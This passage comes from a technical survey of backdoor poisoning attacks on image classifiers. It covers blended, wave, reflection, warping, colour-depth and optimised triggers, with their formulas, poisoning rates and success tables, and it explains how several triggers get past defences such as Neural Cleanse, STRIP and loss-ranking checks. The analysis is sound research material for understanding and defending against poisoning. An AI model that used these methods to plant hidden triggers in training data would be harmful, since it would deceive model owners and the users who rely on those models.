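| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.6% | 99.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Imagenette | 73.5% | 86.7% |

### Faint in training, strong at test time

In every row of Chen and colleagues' table, the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the blend ratio used at test time. A network trained with 115 poisoned images, each blended with noise at a ratio of 0.2, assigned the target label to 1.8% of test images at a ratio of 0.1 and to 97.4% at 0.5. Given the pattern alone, which amounts to a ratio of 1, the network always returned the target label.

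This fits what the network has to learn, which is a boundary between faces with no pattern and faces with a faint one. A stronger pattern lies further out on the same side as the faint one. A weaker pattern may fall short of the boundary, and training on a stronger pattern can move the boundary further away from it. With 1,154 images of noise, the attack succeeded 44.9% of the time at a test ratio of 0.1 when the training ratio was also 0.1, but only 14.2% of the time when the training ratio was 0.2.

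Keeping the pattern faint in the training images and using it at full strength at test time helps the attacker, because people can look through a training dataset, while a test image goes through the classifier once, often with no person watching. However, any automatic check on incoming images is applied to the full-strength pattern.

### Adding a ramp or a wave to correctly labelled images

Chen and colleagues relied on false labels. In *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) instead kept every label correct and added a signal only to training images of the target class. Later papers call this attack SIG.

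They matched the signal to the dataset. MNIST digits stand on a nearly uniform dark background, so they chose a ramp that brightens gradually from left to right:

$$v(i,j) = \frac{jD}{m}$$

Here *i* is the row, *j* the column, *m* the number of columns and *D* the strength. With *D* = 30, each of the 28 columns is about one level brighter than the one before it. People can't see such a gradual change, but a network can easily detect it against a plain background.

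On traffic signs the ramp got lost among the colours and textures of the photographs. There they used a sinusoid, a wave that repeats *f* times across the picture:

$$v(i,j) = D \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

With *D* = 20 and *f* = 6, a 32-pixel-wide sign gets six vertical stripes, which Barni and colleagues describe as almost invisible. A wave would suit MNIST badly because its lower half would be lost on the black background, where pixel values can't go below 0.

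For the digits, they trained with a ramp of strength 30 and tested with the same or a stronger one. The values are ASR:

| Target digit | Share of target class poisoned | Test strength 30 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 77% | 83% | 91% | 93% |
| | 30% | 71% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
| | 40% | 85% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| 4 | 20% | 23% | 27% | 34% | 44% |
| | 30% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
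| | 40% | 69% | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| 7 | 20% | 28% | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| | 30% | 49% | 61% | 77% | 87% |
| | 40% | 70% | 77% | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 20% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 89% |
| | 30% | 73% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
| | 40% | 91% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97% throughout. ASR fell quickly below a 20% share. At the 20% share, the same ramp succeeded 77% of the time for the digit "2" but 23% for "4". For "2", ASR fell slightly when the share rose to 30%, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

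With a danger sign as the target, Barni and colleagues' attack success rate on traffic signs rose from 26% with the faintest test signal to 78% with the strongest. These figures overstate the attack's success because they average over only the seven classes, out of fifteen, that were easiest to redirect.

They also trained one traffic-sign network on two triggers, a six-cycle wave for one target and a three-cycle wave for another. At a test strength of 60, these reached 90% and 67%, again on the seven easiest classes, so the network could evidently distinguish the two waves.

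### Why correct labels make the trigger harder to teach

The training loss explains the difficulty. The usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the image's training label. Each image pushes its label's score up with a strength of 1 − *p*. Suppose a poisoned image shows a 7 with a ramp and carries the false label "3". Because the shape is a 7, *p* is near 0 and the push is near 1 until the network learns the ramp. If the image instead shows a 3 with a ramp and is correctly labelled, the network can learn to recognise it by its shape. Then *p* might be 0.99, which leaves a push of only 0.01 for learning the ramp.

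In training, the ramp always appeared together with the shape of a 3, so both indicated the same label. At test time, the ramp has to outweigh the shape of a 7, which is probably why a stronger test signal helps SIG so much.

Poisoning more of the target class strengthens the network's association between the trigger and that class, but it can also make the network depend on the trigger. Barni and colleagues want the network to treat the signal as sufficient for the target class but not necessary. If most images of a 3 carry the ramp, the network may stop recognising a 3 without one. Guo and colleagues describe an extreme case from 2018, in which Alberti and colleagues altered the blue value of one pixel in every training image of the target class. The network learned the trigger so well that it could no longer classify clean images of that class.

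Barni and colleagues estimate that keeping the correct labels requires about ten times as many poisoned images as an earlier attack that used false labels and poisoned 1% to 4% of the samples. However, their own figure of 20% to 40% is a share of one digit's images, which is only 2% to 4% of MNIST as a whole. A tenfold increase is about right when compared with the blended patterns that Tajalli and colleagues tested, which mostly worked with 0.3% of the whole set poisoned, although the datasets differ.

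### Reflections in glass

A pattern that people can see may still escape suspicion if it has an innocent explanation. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, built an attack called Refool on the reflections that appear when someone photographs an object through a window. It also keeps the labels correct. The formula adds a second image *r* after passing it through a small filter *g*:

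$$T(x) = x + r * g$$

The asterisk stands for convolution, which slides *g* across *r*. The choice of *g* gives three kinds of reflection:

- If the reflected scene is in focus, *g* just dims it to between 5% and 40% of its brightness.
- If the scene is out of focus, *g* blurs it.
- If the glass is thick, *g* produces two copies a few pixels apart, a "ghost" effect.

Refool uses reflections of many photographs as its trigger instead of a single fixed pattern. The attacker starts with 5,000 ordinary photographs, picks 200 at random, and poisons a dataset with their reflections. The attacker then trains a trial network on it and scores each photograph by how many held-out images its reflection causes the network to classify as the target label. Unused photographs receive the median score so that they can also be selected, and the 200 with the highest scores go into the next round. Liu and colleagues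 made this selection once, on German traffic signs, and reused the 200 photographs on every other dataset.

They poisoned 20% of the target class in each test. These are the attack success rates on a ResNet-34 network:

| Dataset | Share of whole set poisoned | BadNets patch | SIG | Refool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs (GTSRB) | 3.16% | 24.1% | 73.3% | 91.7% |
| Belgian signs | 2.31% | 11.4% | 51.9% | 85.7% |
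| Chinese signs | 0.91% | 25.2% | 57.4% | 91.7% |
| Celebrity faces (PubFig) | 0.57% | 42.9% | 69.0% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 3.27% | 15.8% | 63.8% | 82.1% |

The patch column shows how much easy triggers depend on false labels, since the same kind of patch comes close to 100% with false labels. Refool's lead over SIG is less clear-cut because Refool used several rounds of trial networks to pick its reflections, while SIG ran with the default settings from its own paper.

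Refool's changes to an image are not especially small. On the German signs, the mixture of all three reflections had a PSNR of 25.0 decibels and an SSIM of 0.828, while ghost reflections alone had 23.0 decibels and 0.786. Refool's stealth depends on people accepting the result as an ordinary photograph, which pixel measures can't establish. WaNet, a later paper on an attack that warps images, tested this with human inspectors.

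The variety of reflections also made the backdoor harder to remove. When Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer on clean signs, SIG's success rate dropped from 73% to 25% after four passes through the data, while Refool's was still above 60% after fifteen. They then gave the defender full knowledge of each trigger. Subtracting the known wave cut SIG's success rate to 17.3%, but a program for removing reflections only lowered Refool's from 91.7% to 85.0%.

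### How many weak changes add up

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used an even fainter trigger in *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models*. Their trigger raises or lowers each pixel value by a small step *d*, with the signs chosen at random once and reused for every image. They repeat each sign over a small block so that blurring doesn't erase it, and mirror the pattern so that flipping the picture leaves it intact. Unlike perturbations computed from a trained network, this trigger requires no optimisation.

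Their analysis uses the simplest possible detector. It multiplies each of the *M* values in the image by the sign that the trigger has at that place, then adds up the results. Where the trigger is present, every plus meets a plus and every minus meets a minus, so the trigger contributes *d* each time and *dM* in total. The picture's own values get random signs and largely cancel, which leaves a remainder of typical size √(*CM*), where *C* is the average squared pixel value. The ratio of signal to interference is

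$$\frac{dM}{\sqrt{CM}} = d\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{C}}$$

The signal grows with *M*, while the interference grows only with √*M*. If pixel values are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 255, √*C* is about 147. With a step of 4 levels and a threshold halfway between the two cases, the detector recognises the trigger in 77% of 32×32 colour images, which have 3,072 values. It almost never fails on 224×224 colour images, which have 150,528 values.

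The formula also shows that an attacker who spreads the trigger over more values can change each one less. A given success rate requires a given value of *d*²*M*, the total squared change. Suppose an attacker shifts the 27 values of nine colour pixels by 100 levels each, for a total squared change of 270,000. Shifting all 3,072 values of the image by only about 9 levels each gives the same total. The network receives an equally strong signal, but a viewer sees no conspicuous spot, because the eye judges the picture a small area at a time.

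Real networks did better than the simple detector. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, a ResNet-18 reached 95.3% ASR at a step of 4 and 92.5% at a step of 1. The pixels in photographs are not independent, which helps the attacker. Neighbouring areas tend to look alike, so a filter that subtracts one area from the next cancels much of the picture and keeps the pattern.

Wang and colleagues assume the attacker controls training, so these rates can't be compared directly with SIG's. The trigger had no advantage on small images. On CIFAR-10, a BadNets patch at 90% transparency reached 95.7% and had a lower LPIPS (0.0008 against 0.0031 for a step of 4). The dispersed pattern did better on Belgian signs at 224×224 pixels, as the formula predicts.

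### Invisible to people, detectable by a program

A defender's program can add up weak changes, as a network can. Barni and colleagues' ramp is invisible on an MNIST digit, but clean digits have pure black margins, with a pixel value of 0. A program that checked the pixels at the right-hand edge would find a value of 30 instead and flag every ramped training image.

Faint triggers can also be easy to destroy. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that hides a pattern in the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes the value by at most one level. It reached 96.6% ASR with 4% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Wang and colleagues point out that a defender can disable it by randomizing the lowest bits, which doesn't visibly change the image either.

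Cruder checks do fail. Chen and colleagues discarded the 5% of training images furthest from the average image and removed none of the poisoned ones, though they ran this check on two of their other attacks, one of which blended in a pair of glasses. Neural Cleanse missed Refool and the dispersed pattern in tests run by the researchers who designed each attack. STRIP could not separate images with the dispersed pattern from clean CIFAR-10 images because most of the clean images also had scores near zero.

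Even when a trigger is faint in the image, the network has to amplify it, layer by layer, until it outweighs everything else in the image and changes the label. Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces of this amplification in ResNet-18 models with patch and blended triggers. They rated the changes to the image as low to mixed, but the traces inside the model as high on both measures they examined. Triggered images formed a separate group in the network's internal features, and the backdoor depended on a few identifiable channels, the sets of neurons that share a filter.

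## Optimised triggers and poisoning without false labels

When an attacker keeps every label correct, the network has little need to learn the trigger, because it can recognise a dog labelled "dog" from its fur, ears and muzzle. The SIG attack partly overcame this by adding its waves to a fifth or more of the target class's training images.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) tested a plain BadNets patch under this restriction, adding it only to correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. Even with 1,250 images poisoned, a quarter of the target class, ASR passed 50% for just one of the ten possible target classes. With false labels, about 75 images were enough.

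Attackers accept this handicap because false labels are easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the 100 poisoned ones, many of them plainly mislabelled.

The two main remedies are to make the true content of the poisoned pictures harder to learn, so that the network must rely on the trigger, and to optimise the trigger until it is itself strong evidence for the target class.

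### Making the dog harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues take the first course. Their more successful method uses an adversarial perturbation. The attacker takes a separately trained classifier with weights θ and changes a picture *x* with the correct label *y* so that the classifier's loss rises as far as possible:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta)$$

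The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The limit ε is 300 on the 0–255 scale, or about 5 levels per value if the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image. The picture still looks like a dog, but it now contains features that networks associate with another class. The attacker then adds the patch and keeps the label "dog".

The other method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns short lists of numbers into images. The attacker finds the lists that reproduce an image of a dog and an image of, say, a horse, then generates a new image from the list a fifth of the way from the dog's to the horse's.

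With 75 perturbed images and a fully visible patch, the adversarial method exceeded 50% ASR for half of the target classes. The GAN method did worse, perhaps because its images are blurry. A network can learn to use the patch when an image has few other clear features, yet still ignore it on a sharp image. The adversarial images contain misleading features that the patch has to outweigh during training, as it must at test time. The effect of random noise fits this explanation, since adding a little to the poisoned images strengthened the attack, while adding a lot made it ineffective.

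Turner and colleagues also checked that the network relied on the patch. They poisoned 300 pictures of automobiles and tracked the loss on them during training. The loss was low with the patch, but on the same pictures without it, the loss stayed high until the end of training.

Two changes made the trigger more practical. Random flips and crops during training made a patch in one corner nearly useless, so the researchers put a copy in each corner. They also replaced the opaque patch with a faint one that shifts pixel values by only 16 levels. Using the patch at full strength at test time raised ASR to nearly 100% in every case where the faint version had exceeded 20%. This took at least 300 poisoned images, or 6% of the class.

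The attacker here controls only the training data, but knows the network's architecture and has access to similar data. When the perturbations were generated with a different architecture trained on a different dataset, the attack was weaker but still outperformed the plain patch.

### Narcissus: optimising the trigger itself

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, argue that earlier attacks needed so many images because their triggers were arbitrary. A black-and-white square has nothing to do with dogs, so the network has to learn the link from nothing. Narcissus instead looks for a pattern δ that makes pictures of the target class look even more typical of it:

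$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\, t\big)$$

*D_t* is the attacker's collection of target-class images, and ε limits the change to any single pixel value, here to 16 levels out of 255. This perturbation lowers the loss on the correct label, whereas Turner and colleagues' raises it. This perturbation is also a single pattern, shared by all the images, and it serves as the trigger.

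The attacker cannot see the victim's network, so they train a surrogate, *f*_sur, on public images of other things (Tiny-ImageNet when the victim uses CIFAR-10), then briefly on the target-class images. They start with a blank pattern δ, repeatedly adjust it to lower the loss, and cut back any value that exceeds the limit. They add the finished pattern to a few target-class images and, at test time, apply it at three times the strength.

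Zeng and colleagues argue that δ depends little on where a particular network's boundaries with other classes lie, because δ points towards the middle of the target class. That would explain why a surrogate that was never trained on the other classes is good enough.

Their comparison used very few poisoned images:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Narcissus | Label-consistent | Blended pattern, false labels | BadNets patch, false labels |
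|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 97.4% | 3.2% | 78.0% | 88.1% |
| PubFig faces | 3 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 85.8% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

On these figures, an optimised trigger with correct labels outperforms an arbitrary one with false labels. Zeng and colleagues attribute the result on faces partly to the larger images and partly to the faces' similarity to one another, which makes a distinctive pattern easier to find. Later measurements of Narcissus, described below, are much less favourable.

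### Triggers that never appear in the training images

Hidden-trigger attacks keep the trigger out of the training set, whereas in the attacks above, anyone who searches the set can in principle find it. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash introduced the idea in 2020, and Souri and colleagues extended it in 2022 with the Sleeper Agent attack.

Saha and colleagues' method matches features. Let φ(*x*) be the list of numbers that a network computes for an image just before it chooses a label. The attacker takes a picture of a cat with a patch on it, *T*(*x*), and a clean picture of a dog, *z*, and makes slight changes to the dog:

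$$\min_{z'} \; \big\|\phi(z') - \phi(T(x))\big\|^2 \quad \text{with } z' \text{ close to } z$$

The poisoned image looks like a dog and is labelled "dog", but the network's features for it resemble those of the patched cat. Training therefore assigns that region of feature space to "dog". When the attacker later shows the network a real cat with the patch, the image's features fall in the same region, so the network is likely to classify it as a dog.

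This works only if φ stays roughly the same during training. Zeng and colleagues point out that the original tests used a pretrained feature extractor that the attacker knew. A network trained from scratch develops its own features, so the match may disappear.

Sleeper Agent matches gradients instead. A gradient lists how the loss changes with each weight, and so determines how a training step will move the weights. The attacker adjusts the dog picture until

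$$\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(z'), \text{dog}\big) \;\approx\; \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(T(x)), \text{dog}\big)$$

The right-hand side is the gradient from a patched cat image falsely labelled "dog". If the two sides agree, a training step on the harmless-looking image moves the weights as a step on the mislabelled one would. The attack can therefore work on a network trained from scratch, but the attacker needs one or more surrogate models trained on all the classes to calculate the gradients.

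The feature-matching attack and Sleeper Agent both alter only the training data, keep the labels correct, and normally redirect a single source class, such as cats. Zeng and colleagues, who proposed a competing attack, tested both with 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, far fewer than usual. Counting only images from the source class, they measured an ASR of 4.9% for the feature-matching attack and 6.0% for Sleeper Agent.

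### Checkerboard: a trigger from a formula

Narcissus and the hidden-trigger attacks all require a trained surrogate. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives its trigger mathematically. The derivation starts from the fact that neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so a pattern that makes neighbours differ stands out. The dispersed pixel pattern also benefited from this.

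To make this precise, they consider a detector that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a pattern δ at strength α shifts the total by α(*w·δ*), but the total also varies from one photograph to the next. The Fisher discriminant ratio divides the squared shift by this variation, summed over clean and triggered images. With the best choice of weights it equals

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

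Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how pixel values vary together. The ratio is large when δ changes images in a way that photographs rarely differ from one another.

Computing Σ would take data. Yang and colleagues therefore replace its inverse with a general assumption that adjacent pixels have similar brightness, and apply the same pattern *g* to all three colour channels. The task is then to choose values of *g* between −1 and 1 that maximise

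$$\lambda \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} (g_i - g_j)^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where neighbours are pixels that touch horizontally or vertically, and λ and β are positive constants. A squared difference can't exceed 4, which it reaches when one pixel has +1 and the other −1. A single square can't exceed 1. A chessboard of +1s and −1s reaches all these limits at once, because adjacent squares on a chessboard always have opposite colours. The chessboard and its negative are the only solutions, whatever the values of λ and β. At a strength of 10 levels, a flat grey area with the value 128 becomes a fine grid of 138s and 118s.

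The attacker adds this grid to randomly chosen images of the target class and keeps their labels. He needs no other images and no access to the training. These are the main results on a ResNet-18, with the grid at the same strength in training and testing:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of whole set | Share of target class | Strength (levels) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 10 | 95.7% |
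| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 | 96.4% |
| CelebA, 8 classes | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 10 | 100% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 16 | 83.8% |

Unpoisoned networks gave the target label to at most 5.2% of images with the grid, so the poisoning causes the response. On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image produced an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.4%. Vision transformers trained from scratch were more resistant. The ASR on a small one was only 35.8% with 20 poisoned images and 53.6% with 100.

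The derivation finds the pattern that stands out most under its assumptions, which may not be the one a network learns most easily. Yang and colleagues tested this with eight patterns at the same strength and poison count. Random noise scored 0.6%, vertical stripes 84.0%, horizontal stripes 58.4% and a chessboard with 2×2-pixel squares 33.9%. When they estimated Σ from the real CIFAR-10 images and optimised the Fisher ratio numerically, the result scored 10.2%. Restricting the pattern to brightness, by requiring it to be the same in every colour channel, raised that to 93.5%. A high Fisher ratio is therefore not enough, and much of the success depends on this restriction, which the researchers justify by general properties of images and vision networks. The theory also does not explain the gap between vertical and horizontal stripes, which it ranks equally on a square image.

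Yang and colleagues also re-ran older attacks on CIFAR-10, first with 20 images and a common limit of 10 levels in training, then with 500 images and each attack's published settings:

| Attack | ASR, 20 images | ASR, 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 0.6% | 23.1% |
| SIG | 0.4% | 92.5% |
| Sleeper Agent (one source class) | 0.7% | 61.3% |
| Narcissus | 0.5% | 50.1% |
| Checkerboard | 95.7% | 100% |

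The Narcissus row is hard to reconcile with the 97.4% that Zeng and colleagues reported for 25 images. The lower limit and weaker test trigger may explain much of the difference in the 20-image test, but they can't explain the 50.1% result, which used twenty times as many images and published settings. Each figure comes from researchers promoting their own attack, and neither is a reliable estimate of how well Narcissus would work elsewhere.

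### IU: a faint trigger for every class

Optimisation can also help an attacker willing to use false labels. *IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own faint trigger, so the attacker can choose any label at test time. The attacker can alter training images and labels and has a public pretrained classifier, but knows nothing about the victim's network.

Poisoning hundreds of images for every class would be conspicuous, so the triggers have to help one another. The attacker uses the pretrained classifier to give each class a code of 50 zeros and ones, and links classes whose codes differ in fewer than five places. A graph convolutional network, which computes an output for each class from its own code and those of linked classes, then generates the triggers. Similar classes receive related triggers, and learning one makes the others easier to learn.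 The training loss for this generator is

$$(1-\beta)\,\max\big(0,\; p - \text{PSNR}\big) \;+\; \beta\, L\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x+T_y),\, y\big)$$

The first term penalises a trigger *T_y* that lowers the image's PSNR below a threshold *p*, normally 30 decibels. The second term rewards a trigger that makes the pretrained classifier *f*_pre predict *y*.

With two poisoned images per class (0.16% of the training set), IU averaged 72.0% ASR over all classes, compared with 0.4% for an earlier attack with more visible triggers. With eight per class, the difference was small, with IU at 93.8% and the earlier attack at 92.9%. The paper's abstract reports an ASR of up to 91.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, but its detailed results give 91.3% at 0.62%.

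Without the links between classes, ASR at 30 decibels fell from 91.3% to 15.1%. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes do little to reinforce one another, IU reached an ASR of only 23.3% at the 0.16% poisoning rate.

### Stealth in training and at test time

All these attackers are data-only, but they differ in what they hide and when. The first four rows of this table give the pixel limits from Zeng and colleagues' comparison:

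| Attack | Labels | What the attacker needs | Largest change in training (levels of 255) | Largest change at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | Correct | Data from all classes | 16 | 255 |
| Feature matching | Correct | Source and target images, feature extractor | 16 | 255 |
| Sleeper Agent | Correct | Surrogate trained on all classes | 16 | 255 |
| Narcissus | Correct | Target-class images, related public images | 16 | 48 |
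| Checkerboard | Correct | Target-class images | 10 or 16 | Same, or stronger if the attacker chooses |
| IU | False | Training images, pretrained classifier | PSNR threshold instead | Same trigger |

The claim of stealth is strongest for the training images. Turner and colleagues ran their own poisoned images through the loss-ranking check and found none that were clearly mislabelled, though they did the judging themselves. IU's triggers are faint, but its poisoned images have the wrong labels, so the same check could expose them.

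At test time, the first three attacks use a patch at full contrast, which anyone watching the incoming images could see. Amplifying the Narcissus trigger threefold lowers the PSNR by about 9.5 decibels. Checkerboard depends least on amplification, and its unamplified grid has a PSNR of about 28 decibels on CIFAR-10. FREAK, a detector for triggers made of fine detail, still caught 49% of the test images with that grid, but it also flagged 14% of clean ones.

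Poisoning with correct labels can also reduce accuracy on clean images of the target class. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in a class, the network misclassified all clean images of that class, as also happened in the one-pixel attack by Alberti and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the target class separately, and their attack, Narcissus, did not reduce it on CIFAR-10 (94.1%, compared with 93.6% for a clean model). Yang and colleagues poisoned 40% of the target class when they tested Checkerboard on ImageNet, but they report only the average accuracy across all 100 classes, which would fall by at most one percentage point even if the network misclassified every clean image of the target class.

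## Warping, colour changes and other transformations as triggers

A transformation trigger rearranges the image's own pixels or re-encodes their values, for example by bending the picture slightly, rounding its colours or rotating it by a few degrees. Patches, blends and waves instead add a new pattern to the image.

The rule is the same for every image, but the resulting pixel changes differ. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, write these changes as *R(x)* = *T(x)* − *x* and set two conditions on the model, for any two different images *x* and *x′*:

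$$f(x + R(x)) = t, \qquad f(x + R(x')) = y$$

The first condition is the usual one, that a triggered image gets the target label. The second requires the backdoor to stay inactive when someone copies the changes from one picture onto another. The SIG attack fails the second because it adds the same wave to every picture. Some attackers train a separate network to restyle images, but the transformations described here need only a formula.

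### WaNet: bending the picture

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, chose warping because people easily spot foreign content in a picture but are bad at noticing small geometric distortions. The attacker creates one warping field, which gives every pixel position a small horizontal and vertical displacement, and applies it to all triggered images:

1. Lay a *k*×*k* grid of control points over the image and draw two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point, one for each direction.
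2. Divide all the numbers by their average absolute value and multiply them by a strength *s*, so that the average displacement at the control points is exactly *s*.
3. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fills in the values between control points smoothly, so that neighbouring pixels move almost together.
4. Clip any displacement that points outside the image, since this would leave a suspicious blank margin.
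5. Build the new image by giving each pixel the value found at its displaced position in the old one.

Nguyen and Tran used *k* = 4 and *s* = 0.5. The whole trigger therefore comes from 32 random numbers, and the control points move by half a pixel on average in each direction.

A displaced position usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, a method called bilinear interpolation. Suppose a pixel has the value 100, its right-hand neighbour 140, the pixel below it 110 and the one diagonally below 150. If the field points 0.3 pixels to the right and 0.2 pixels down, the new value is

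$$0.7 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 100 + 0.3 \cdot 0.8 \cdot 140 + 0.7 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 110 + 0.3 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 150 = 114$$

If all four pixels had the value 100, the result would also be 100. The warp therefore changes edges and textures but leaves evenly coloured areas unchanged. Unlike a patch or an added wave, it does not add a constant amount to a filter's output.

The attacker trains the network with 10% of the images warped and falsely labelled. Another 20% serve a different purpose, explained below, and the last column concerns them:

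| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy on images with a randomly altered warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2% | 99.6% | 93.6% |
| GTSRB | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| CelebA, 8 classes | 79.0% | 99.3% | 76.7% |

Eight random fields on CIFAR-10 gave an average ASR of 99.4% with little variation, so the result does not depend on which field is drawn. A coarser grid or a lower strength reduced ASR. Nguyen and Tran explain that the warped images then look so much like clean ones that the network treats their false labels as ordinary labelling errors. A lower poisoning rate may also reduce ASR. In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran WaNet with 5% of the images poisoned and measured an ASR of 96.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 67.7% on GTSRB.

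To test whether the warp still triggers the backdoor after being photographed, Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean photographs correctly and gave the target label to 96% of the warped ones. However, software had warped the images before they appeared on the screen, so the test doesn't show that an attacker could trigger the backdoor by bending a real object.

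### Noise mode: telling one warp from another

A network trained only on clean and warped images had similar accuracy and ASR, but Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor. The reconstructed trigger was a small set of scattered dots. Nguyen and Tran concluded that the network had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping process instead of the warp itself. The slight blur from averaging neighbouring pixels may be one of these artefacts.

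The remedy is a third kind of training image, called noise mode. The program adds random numbers to the chosen field, warps the image with the result and keeps the correct label. With 10% of the images in attack mode and 20% in noise mode, only about a third of the warped images carry the target label. An artefact common to all warped images is then a poor predictor of that label, so the network has to recognise the chosen field. After this training, all four models passed Neural Cleanse. For the target class "airplane", Neural Cleanse reconstructed a large trigger shaped like an airplane, as it did for a clean model.

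The program picks one of the three modes at random for each image. Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker controls the whole training process. An attacker who controls only the data could insert the noisy images into the dataset in advance, but would then have to alter about 30% of it.

The last column of the table shows that the network ignores the altered warps. But according to the paper's formula, the program draws the random numbers separately for every pixel, which makes the altered fields much rougher than the chosen field. The test therefore doesn't show how the network responds to a different smooth warp.

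### BppAttack: fewer colour levels

A typical image file stores each colour value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. BppAttack, whose name refers to bits per pixel, rounds every value to the nearest of 2^*d* evenly spaced levels:

$$T(x) = \frac{255}{2^d - 1}\;\text{round}\!\left(\frac{x\,(2^d-1)}{255}\right)$$

Wang and colleagues normally use *d* = 5, which leaves 32 levels. A value of 100 gives 100 × 31 / 255 = 12.16 inside the brackets, which rounds to 12 and becomes 12 × 255 / 31 = 98.7. A value of 103 rounds up to level 13 and becomes 106.9. The levels are 8.2 apart, so rounding moves a value by at most 4.1.

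In a clear sky or another smooth area, rounding turns a gradual change of shade into visible bands. Dithering hides them by passing each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. If a pixel is 1.3 levels too dark after rounding, the program brightens the next few pixels by a total of 1.3 levels before rounding them. This keeps the average shade of the area about right and replaces the bands with fine grain.

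Such a small change is hard for a network to learn, so the attacker, who again controls the training, uses a contrastive loss, which pulls together the network's features for images with the same label and pushes apart those for different labels. The attacker also generates adversarial examples that lead the network to the target label and includes them as negative examples. The network learns to disregard other small perturbations and reserve the target label for rounded colours. The adversarial examples serve much the same purpose as WaNet's noise mode. On CIFAR-10, the model's anomaly index was above the Neural Cleanse threshold of 2 after ordinary training and below it after contrastive training. Wang and colleagues don't report ASR for the ordinary training, so it is unclear how much the backdoor itself needs the contrastive method.

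ASR was between 99.8% and 99.99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked well with 64 levels but weakened with 128, where no value moves by more than about one level. Tajalli and colleagues later showed on Tiny-ImageNet that the attack also needs many poisoned images.

Wang and colleagues suggest that defenders check colour depth. The check could be simple, because an image rounded to 32 levels has at most 32 different values in each colour channel, always from the same set, while a photograph usually has many more. Saving the triggered image as a JPEG would make the rounding harder to detect, but it would also disturb the trigger.

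### How well people spot these triggers

Nguyen and Tran made a triggered copy of each of 25 traffic-sign images, explained the attack to 40 people and asked them which of the 50 images were genuine. Wang and colleagues repeated the test and added BppAttack. Someone guessing at random would misjudge about half of the images.

| Trigger | Triggered images misjudged, first test | All images misjudged, first test | All images misjudged, second test |
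|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Blended pattern | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| SIG wave | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Refool reflection | 2.3% | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| WaNet | 38.6% | 28.0% | 30.9% |
| BppAttack | – | – | 49.4% |

These results count against Refool's claim that a reflection passes as part of an ordinary photograph, since participants judged only 2.3% of the reflected images to be genuine. However, they knew what to look for, and an inspector checking thousands of ordinary photographs might notice less. WaNet's most recognisable images included a round sign that was no longer quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. Warping is probably harder to hide in traffic signs because people know what shape they should be.

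With BppAttack, people did no better than chance. Both tests come from researchers promoting an attack of their own, but their figures for the five triggers included in both are close.

### Color Backdoor: the same shift for every pixel

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Color Backdoor*, describe a trigger that a data-only attacker can use. It moves every pixel by the same three numbers in a colour space:

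$$p_i' = p_i + (t_1, t_2, t_3)$$

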